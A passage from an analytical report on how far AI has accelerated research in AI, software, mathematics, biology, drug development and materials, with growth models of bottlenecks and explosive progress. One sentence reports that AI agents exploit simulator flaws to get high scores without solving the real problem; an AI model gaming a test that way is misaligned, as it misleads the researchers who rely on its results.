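Hebenstreit and colleagues divide a biomedical project into nine tasks: synthesising existing knowledge, forming hypotheses, designing the experiment, obtaining ethics approval and permits, running the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper, and publishing it. They class only running the experiment as physical. They searched the literature up to March 2025 for reported speed-ups and took twenty figures from sixteen publications. Most were either below 3x or much higher (above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones). They used the low cluster to estimate a 2x speed-up for the AI of that time, and the high cluster to estimate the maximum speed-ups.

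The estimate of the cognitive ceiling is based on only three systems. One wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, while Wikipedia editors report spending 10 to 40 hours. Another finished a gene-activity analysis in five minutes, while specialist facilities allow 10 to 12 hours. The third went from a literature search to finished computational experiments in about eight hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. All of this work happens on computers. The three systems averaged between 130 and 225 times human speed, so a ceiling of 100 times is cautious for tasks like these, but the results are weak evidence of how much faster AI could choose a good research question. More studies support the physical ceiling, though many of them measured machines that handle several samples at once.

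Hebenstreit and colleagues illustrate the ceilings with a hypothetical 36-month project. Cognitive work takes 24 months and laboratory work takes 12, including three months of biological processes that cannot be sped up. Doubling the speed of everything else shortens the project to 19.5 months. Speeding up both kinds of work to their ceilings shortens it to 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and the biological processes then take up 83% of the time. Reaching only the cognitive ceiling would speed up the project by a factor of 3, and reaching only the physical ceiling would speed it up by a factor of 1.3.

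Eight biomedical researchers then each filled in an online questionnaire about a project they had led or coordinated and published in a prominent journal such as *Immunity* or *Nature*. The projects had lasted 72 months on average, and cognitive tasks had taken up 73% of that time. The researchers had to imagine that everyone involved, including ethics committees and journals, had access to extremely capable AI.

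Even so, most of them thought the ceilings too high for the central scientific tasks. All seven who answered the question on experiment design called a hundredfold speed-up an overestimate. Seven of the eight also thought the ceiling for forming hypotheses was too high, and seven said the same about running experiments twenty-five times as fast. They were more willing to accept large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found the ceiling for ethics approval plausible, and two more thought it too low. These answers make sense if much of the time in such procedures is spent waiting. One study estimated that peer review takes 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours on a review.

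The questionnaire also listed twelve possible limits. The highest-ranked was the scientific community's capacity to absorb, verify and build on a much larger volume of findings. Six of the eight researchers called this a major or crucial limit, and the other two called it moderate. Five considered the need for human ethical judgement a major limit. Opinions differed widely on biological and physical time limits, which three called crucial and one called insignificant. That difference probably reflects their projects, since one researcher had to take blood from 200 people and another had to wait three months to see the effect of an intervention.

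Eight people are too few to represent biomedicine. They also saw the published speed-ups in the questionnaire before giving their opinions. If that had any effect, it probably drew their answers towards the ceilings, so their doubts deserve some weight.

Their timelines also show how much a single unreformed institution could slow a project. Publication took about 13.6 of the 72 months. If journals kept their present pace while every other task reached its maximum speedup, the whole project would go about 4.9 times faster. A group that wants to use a finding itself can skip peer review, but a hospital or regulator usually wants peer review before relying on a new protection.

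One respondent described a project that had spent twelve months optimising the wrong thing, a problem that no speed-up factor captures. The respondent doubted that faster AI with human-level judgement would have helped. An automated laboratory that ran day and night could waste money faster than one staffed by people.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also deliberately leave out changes of method, such as replacing experiments on living tissue with simulations. Their tenfold figure therefore applies only to research done with today's methods, and a field that found a substitute for its slowest experiments could exceed it.

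### How quickly anyone can check a result

AI can now generate candidate answers quickly, so checking them is the slow stage in many fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that automating idea generation will only move the backlog to laboratory testing unless institutions and equipment change too. For example, software can predict millions of new crystal structures, but somebody still has to verify them, partly by making and measuring the materials.

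Suppose a laboratory can test 100 candidates a month and 5% of them work. A thousand times as many candidates would still give it five successes a month. If AI ranked the candidates well enough that 20% of those tested worked, the laboratory would have twenty successes a month at the same testing speed. AI can therefore speed up a field where testing is slow, but mostly by choosing better candidates to test. Two AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw the same difficulty in their own field. They thought that AI would have little trouble producing ideas but much more trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

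In mathematics and software, a computer can often check a result within seconds. Researchers therefore learn quickly whether an attempt has worked, and developers can train an AI model on its own attempts and on whether each one succeeded. Chan and colleagues expect progress in domains such as biology to depend more on slower, noisier and costlier feedback from the real world. The gap between fields could widen as AI improves, because AI improves fastest where checking was already fast.

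Tomašev and colleagues consider two alternatives to physical tests. AI could look for answers in existing records, such as those of hospitals, but these show what happened under past conditions and reveal correlations more readily than causes. It could also run simulations, but these are often crude approximations, and AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that produce a high score without solving the real problem. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters to reduce the number of physical tests, but do not expect them to replace the tests altogether.

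The cost of checking results can change over time. The price of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years, partly because of clinical trials. In high-energy physics, testing a theory may require a facility that takes years to build. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the acceleration of science may be "highly jagged".

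### Data and computing power

AI cannot deduce facts that nobody has recorded. Hebenstreit and colleagues point out that published papers often leave out failed experiments and the exact conditions of successful ones, so a model trained on them overestimates how often experiments succeed. Three of their eight respondents called the lack of good input data a crucial limit. Participants in five of the interviews with AI researchers also named data as a constraint. Biologists have to run experiments to get the missing data, so laboratory time limits how quickly they can fill the gap.

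AI research is also limited by data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems more capable than themselves. Training systems on their own checked attempts eases the shortage, but mainly in fields where checking is quick.

Computing power is the main experimental resource in AI research, since testing an idea usually means training or running a model. Nobody yet knows how much this limits progress. If informative experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited available data suggest that software improvements alone cannot start an accelerating loop. But researchers could test many ideas on the same chips if small experiments predicted large-scale results. Chan and colleagues report that such extrapolation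 already works in some cases and consider the question open.

### Work that must happen in sequence

Some work takes time because each step needs the result of the one before. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

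Most growth models set no limit on how much additional research effort can speed up progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for crowding by raising research effort to the power of 3/4, so doubling the effort increases the pace of progress by 68% instead of 100%. Ten thousand times the effort still gives a thousand times the pace, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find, and the formula allows any pace if the effort is large enough. The paper also mentions an alternative, credited to Trammell, in which researchers divide up the most easily divisible tasks first, so each further increase in effort helps less.

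Trammell's own model caps useful research effort at the amount that current methods can divide up and recombine. Below that cap, useful effort equals the raw supply of researchers and equipment. He calls these methods parallelisation technology. They include simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. He thinks that researchers were usually scarcer than ways of organising them in the past. Automation could quickly reverse that.

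The ceiling's effect on progress depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of accelerating progress are unaffected. If it improves more slowly than that supply grows but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

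AI research faces this ceiling too, although all of it takes place on computers. Some of the calculations in a training run must be done one after another, which would take less time with faster chips but not with more of them. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest runs can take three months or more. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and don't need years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large but finite one-time jump. He also says that hardly anyone has studied how high the ceiling is. One test he proposes is to give ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

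### One project sooner or many at once

Many reported speed-ups measure how much a laboratory gets done rather than how soon any one result arrives. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which an automated chemistry workflow completed 688 experiments in eight days. They count this as roughly a fortyfold speed-up, since a person would need about half a day for each experiment. But the system ran around the clock and handled sixteen samples in parallel, so a chemist who needed only one result would have gained far less.

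*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of human work with AI assistants, makes this distinction by contrasting Amdahl's law, which describes how much sooner extra processors can finish a fixed task, with Gustafson's law of 1988, which describes how much more work they can complete in the same time. In the paper's terms, more agents can do more routine work, but the novel part of a task still depends on a person's judgement.

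Running more attempts in parallel saves time when success usually takes several tries. Suppose that each attempt at a protection takes two years and has a one in five chance of working. A single team making one attempt after another would wait ten years on average. Ten teams working in parallel would have an 89% chance of at least one success after the first two years and an average wait of about 2.2 years, a speed-up of about 4.5. A thousand teams would bring the average wait down to almost exactly two years, but no number of teams could bring it below that, so the speed-up can't exceed five unless each attempt takes less time.

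The calculation assumes that the ten attempts fail independently. Trammell notes that copies of one AI model have highly correlated biases, so ten AI-led teams may all choose the same wrong approach and be little more likely to succeed than a single team. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

### Whether fast fields pull slow ones along

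Fields supply one another with tools. Better software helps engineers design chips, faster chips allow larger simulations, and simulations can replace some laboratory work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of such an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The model has two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, these gains eventually speed up research in the original sector. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

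Growth is explosive in this model if the growth rate keeps rising, which happens when the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a single field where AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r > 1, where r is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of effort then improves the technology by more than is needed to produce the next doubling. A 2025 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite estimates r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though with large uncertainty. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, then roughly eighteen months after full automation, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

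Suppose now that there are two fields, and leave out the economic loop. Let m₁₂ be the percentage by which field 1 eventually advances when field 2 advances by 1%, after diminishing returns, and define m₂₁, m₁₁ and m₂₂ in the same way. If m₁₁ and m₂₂ are both below 1, neither field can accelerate indefinitely by itself. Together they can if

m₁₂ · m₂₁ > (1 − m₁₁) · (1 − m₂₂).

With invented values of 0.7 for software's effect on itself, 0.5 for hardware's effect on itself, and 0.4 for each field's effect on the other, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.15. Growth is then explosive, although it would not be in either field alone.

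*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account by the same four authors, estimates that if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth would be 13%, and 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. It also estimates that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring the threshold closer as automating one in final goods production. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's output becomes infinite. No real economy can reach that point, so the date is best read as the time by which the model no longer describes anything possible.

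These results depend on how easily plentiful work can replace scarce work. The basic model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises the output of each task to the power of its share and multiplies the results together. If AI does half the tasks and its output on them grows a hundredfold, total output grows by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10, and can keep growing without limit as AI's output increases. The bottleneck formula, which treats every task as indispensable, gives a factor of 1.98 for the same change and never more than 2. If AI does only 5% of tasks, a millionfold increase in its output on them doubles total output under Cobb-Douglas but raises it by at most about 5% under the bottleneck formula.

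Davidson and colleagues say that the 13% threshold rests on this simplification and that they consider bottlenecks important. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less, and the resulting growth trails off. They find that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Under Amdahl's law, for example, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% raises the maximum speedup tenfold each time. This works when the bottleneck is a task that AI has not yet learned. More automation does not shorten a fixed wait, such as a three-month observation period, though a different method might avoid it.

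Even where the links between fields are strong, a slow field that speeds up may fall further behind. Suppose a slow field advances 1% a year through its own efforts and gains another 0.1% for every 1% advance in a fast field. While the fast field advances 2% a year, the slow one advances 1.2%. If AI speeds up the fast field thirtyfold, to 60% a year, the slow field's rate rises to 7%, nearly six times what it was, but it falls behind faster than before. If the link were a tenth as strong, the slow field would speed up by a factor of only about 1.6 and fall behind faster still.

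It is uncertain how long this will last, because estimates of when growth would explode vary widely. The six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues add that an economy only just past the threshold might need many decades to reach explosive growth. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that even AI systems generally more capable than people might not greatly accelerate other technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

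A short period of unevenness does much less harm than a lasting one. Suppose that a danger and the protection against it would both arrive in year 20 at the ordinary pace, but the danger's field immediately speeds up tenfold, so the danger arrives in year 2. If the protection's field keeps its ordinary pace for those two years and then also speeds up tenfold, the protection arrives in year 3.8, leaving an exposure gap of 1.8 years. If the protection's field never speeds up, the gap is 18 years.

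## How much AI has sped up software, mathematics, biology and materials

A speed-up factor measures years of progress, but few published figures do. Most measure how much people produce, how many hours they save, or how well a model performs on a test. These measures can give very different results even within one organisation. At Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the company's models improved about twice as fast as before.

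### Code and output at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before early 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae reported from the company's October securities filing that Claude's share had passed 90% by September.

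These figures are loose measures of output. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The rise from eight to forty-five within one quarter is even harder to interpret as a productivity gain. It probably reflects how freely engineers now let Claude write code by itself, and the two figures may count code differently.

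Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody had planned to spend four years on them, so they did not make the next model arrive four years sooner.

When Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced four times as much with AI as they would have without it, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. A 2025 experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gives good reason to doubt such estimates. Programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI,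 yet believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. This share of the work is a poor measure of speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to a factor of 1.35. But Claude also helps with much of the work that people lead.

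The largest gains come on tasks where people have already defined the goal and the test. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. A company's overall research does not speed up by the same factor, because researchers still have to decide what to train.

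### Whether the models improve faster

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to estimating a speed-up factor. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale based on their results on many benchmarks. If the index rises as much in one year as it used to in two, progress on that scale has doubled in speed.

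METR found that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but this claim is broader than the evidence, because the benchmark index covers only tasks with answers that are easy to check.

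*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If that share is right, AI alone accounts for a speedup factor of about 1.7. Before the assessment, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

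It is much less certain that AI caused the acceleration than that the acceleration happened. METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause, and Anthropic's staff disagreed, with some guessing in informal polls that AI made them twelve times as fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared and no other change of pace. The unreleased models contradict that reading, but outsiders cannot examine them.

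After METR published its assessment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running page of notes, offered a different explanation, that Anthropic's acceleration could come from the same improvement in training that had sped up OpenAI a year or so earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* records that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies began to train models to reason at length. Most of that change came from OpenAI, and nobody attributed it to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

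This fits another METR result, in which the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. AI assistance may still have contributed, since Anthropic's staff could have adopted better training methods and better coding agents at the same time. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be stronger evidence that AI assistance contributed, because OpenAI had already gained from reasoning training in 2024.

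Faster progress on benchmarks may also carry over poorly to ordinary work. Anthropic says that the length of task models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, rather than every seven as before. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those measured at OpenAI and 41 times those measured at Google. The lengths measured at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated ones.

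### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that could show a second acceleration. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should track how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. The usual measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

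OpenAI's record of loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If loss here is the natural logarithm of perplexity, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

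A recovery from earlier trouble can explain the change, but a late start on reasoning training cannot, because loss does not depend on that training. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the ideas its researchers had developed in the meantime, and used computing power it had not been able to use well before.

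The long period of slow improvement certainly inflates the factor of seven. Loss fell by an average of about 0.045 a year from GPT-3.5 to late 2026, by a rough calculation from the two slopes. That is only twice the earlier rate, even with the recent surge included. The catch-up explanation is weaker as a forecast. If OpenAI was only catching up, the fall should slow once the stored-up ideas run out, but by November the rapid fall had lasted less than a year.

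Loss is also a poor guide to overall progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the test sample is small. In response, Kaplan (2026) published a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

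The capability indices do not show the same break as OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR researchers suggested on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use a long output, and measuring how well they predict one piece of text at a time does not capture this. METR calls this a hypothesis. Until somebody tests it, the sevenfold figure describes one part of model training at one company and cannot be used as a speed-up factor for AI research.

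### Choosing the next experiment

Faster coding helps less if researchers run the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models and human experts choose experiments, separately from how well they code, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Each model or expert proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the best expert attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison.

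The test compares the computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

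The models' final scores, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Both trends are possible because returns diminish within a project. A researcher who reaches the expert's result in half the time can spend the other half on improvements, but these are harder to find. The recent models therefore save much computing time without yet producing correspondingly better research.

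The problems were also tidier than real research. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so models had to work out whether they were making progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, but an older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, whereas one leading model rarely repeated a run.

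None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the reason may be that 40 hours on one processor is too little for an invention, rather than that AI can only refine existing ideas.

A multiplier of 2.3 applies only to the experimental part of a project. If experiments take 60% of the time and nothing else changes, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of about 1.5 for the whole project. TasteVal also does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

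### Mathematics

When Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark launched its set of very hard problems, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated. These scores show that mathematicians can hand over much harder problems than a year earlier, but they do not measure how much faster mathematics advances as a result.

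A proof of an open problem is itself progress in mathematics. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. Its system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. A month later Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. A team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano produced the proof, and a computer checked the main theorems.

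A fair speed-up factor for mathematics would require a list of problems chosen in advance, with the outcome for each. Dividing the years a conjecture stood open by the days the AI needed gives a factor of about two thousand for Aaronson-Ambainis, which dates from 2009. That figure is misleading because few people worked on the problem full time in those years, and companies announce successful runs far more often than failed ones.

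Mathematics is probably the field where AI has sped up discovery the most, because computers can check formal proofs so quickly. The slower part is now the human work of understanding the proofs and deciding which questions matter. Human experts did keep up with the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson, who co-posed it, reported within weeks that they had gone through the proof and understood it.

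### Biology and medicine

Biologists can delegate much less of their decision-making to AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent received the information a laboratory had at some point and had to choose the next step. The researchers graded that choice against the laboratory's actual decision. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. No agent met more than 9% of the criteria on designing experiments, and none met any of the 13 criteria on which experiment should come first.

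The agents seemed to have the knowledge they needed. In one task, a compound caused a strong early signal in dying cells, and the question was whether the signal was killing them. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. GPT-6 Astra's score on the task rose from 20% to 75% after Reilly and colleagues added a sentence advising it to start with the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a correlate. A biologist who supplies such hints could get much more from the same model than its scores without them suggest.

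LabBench comes from a startup that sells this kind of data and benefits if models look deficient. Each agent attempted each task only once. The laboratory's actual decision may also not have been the best available. TasteVal avoids this last problem by scoring results, which is possible because an experiment on a processor finishes within hours. In biology, each experiment takes weeks because cells need time to grow, so a poor choice wastes far more time.

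The early stages of drug development have become faster. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) describes a lung disease treatment that went from the choice of a biological target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, with AI used for both steps. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, chose the candidate in early 2021. Results from a 71-patient trial came out in 2025, and larger trials were still needed. Even if AI had produced the candidate in a day, the results would have come only about 18 months sooner.

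AI could also help by sending better candidates into trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety and dosage, well above the historical average. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, similar to the rate for drugs found by other means. Only a handful had reached Phase II, so that figure could change considerably.

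If the pattern holds, AI has improved the molecules more than the understanding of disease. If Phase I success rose from 50% to 85% and the later phases stayed as they are, 1.7 times as many drugs would reach patients for each candidate that enters trials. But none of them would arrive sooner, which matters if the danger is a single new disease.

### Materials

The gap between what AI has predicted and what laboratories have made is widest in materials science. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures and classed about 380,000 of them as stable, compared with roughly 48,000 stable crystals known before. Cheetham and Seshadri examined the predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were variations on known materials or contained radioactive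 elements that made them impractical.

Automated laboratories are meant to shorten the time between predicting a material and using it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous operation. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) reanalysed the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The automated analysis had mistaken disordered versions of known compounds for the new, ordered compounds that the software had predicted. The robots mixed and heated powders quickly, but identifying the products still required expert judgement.

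The most striking estimate of AI's effect on materials research has been discredited. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents when they used AI. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Toner-Rodgers had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. By then, economists had cited it widely as evidence that AI speeds up research. There is no comparable estimate of how many more materials AI helps a company discover.

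### More results and narrower science

Surveys of working scientists suggest much smaller gains than the best cases. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 45-hour week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times if all the saved time goes back into research. The researchers estimated the savings themselves, and two of the three organisations behind the survey, Google and Google DeepMind, sell AI.

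About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said that it had shrunk. The bottleneck formula predicts a growing backlog when hypotheses become easier to generate but not to test. The backlog can grow even if a laboratory tests more hypotheses than before, as long as it generates new ones faster than it tests them.

AI benefits individual scientists in ways that may not extend to science as a whole. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) analysed 41 million natural science papers. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI research covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. They tended to concentrate on topics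 where data were already plentiful.

A rising number of papers need not mean more progress. If many groups apply the same tools to the same data, they produce more papers about questions that were already well covered. Much of the difference in output may not come from AI, because ambitious and well-funded scientists probably adopted it first. Most of the papers in the study predate AI agents, so it provides little evidence about the tools of 2026.

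The best reply is that the narrowing is small compared with the increase in volume. Suppose a field triples its research effort but spreads it over 5% fewer topics. Each remaining topic then receives about 3.2 times as much effort. Using the allowance for duplicated work from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, progress is about 2.4 times as fast on each topic and about 2.2 times as fast across the field, compared with 2.3 times without any narrowing. Anthropic adds that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, which AI now does well, and little from sudden insights.

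That reply holds only if three times as many papers represent three times as much useful work, which nobody has shown. It also treats all topics as equally important. Research on protection against a new pathogen or an unfamiliar kind of accident starts with little data, so it could be among the topics that researchers leave. A field's average speed-up would then make such protection seem closer than it is.

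The table gives the most informative measure for each field. Only the first row is an estimate of how much overall progress has sped up, so the measures can't be used to rank the fields.

| Field | Best measure | Size of effect | Stage now limiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Progress on a capability index at Anthropic | About 1.9 times the earlier pace, perhaps 1.7 from AI alone | Choosing problems; running large experiments |
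| Software engineering | Output, as staff estimate it | About 4 times, probably less | Human review of code |
| Mathematics | Ability on FrontierMath Tier 4, and open problems solved | From about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months; no reliable speed-up factor | Choosing questions and understanding proofs |
| Laboratory biology | Ability to choose the next step | About 41% of criteria met, at most 9% on experiment design | Experiment design and the growth of cells |
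| Drug development | Success rate by trial phase, as of 2024 | 80–90% in Phase I, about 40% in Phase II | Clinical trials |
| Materials | Output of predicted structures, as of 2023 | About 380,000 classed as stable, few of proven use | Making and identifying the materials |
| Science in general | Time saved, as scientists report it | Nearly 7 hours a week, a factor of about 1.2 | Testing hypotheses |

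## Software: finding flaws and fixing them

Computer security offers the best comparison so far between a danger and the protection against it, because attackers and defenders can use the same AI models and both leave public records. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its owner does not want, such as hand over data or obey the outsider's commands. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. For a single flaw, the exposure gap begins when an attacker has an exploit and lasts until the owners of the affected machines have installed the patch.

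Before owners can install a fix, someone has to find the flaw and report it to the software's maintainers, who must write the fix and release it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but installing fixes depends on millions of separate owners and has, if anything, become slower.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The number of newly published flaws more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that time, experts expected 96,000 for the whole year, but the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 in October, the latest in a run of monthly records (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

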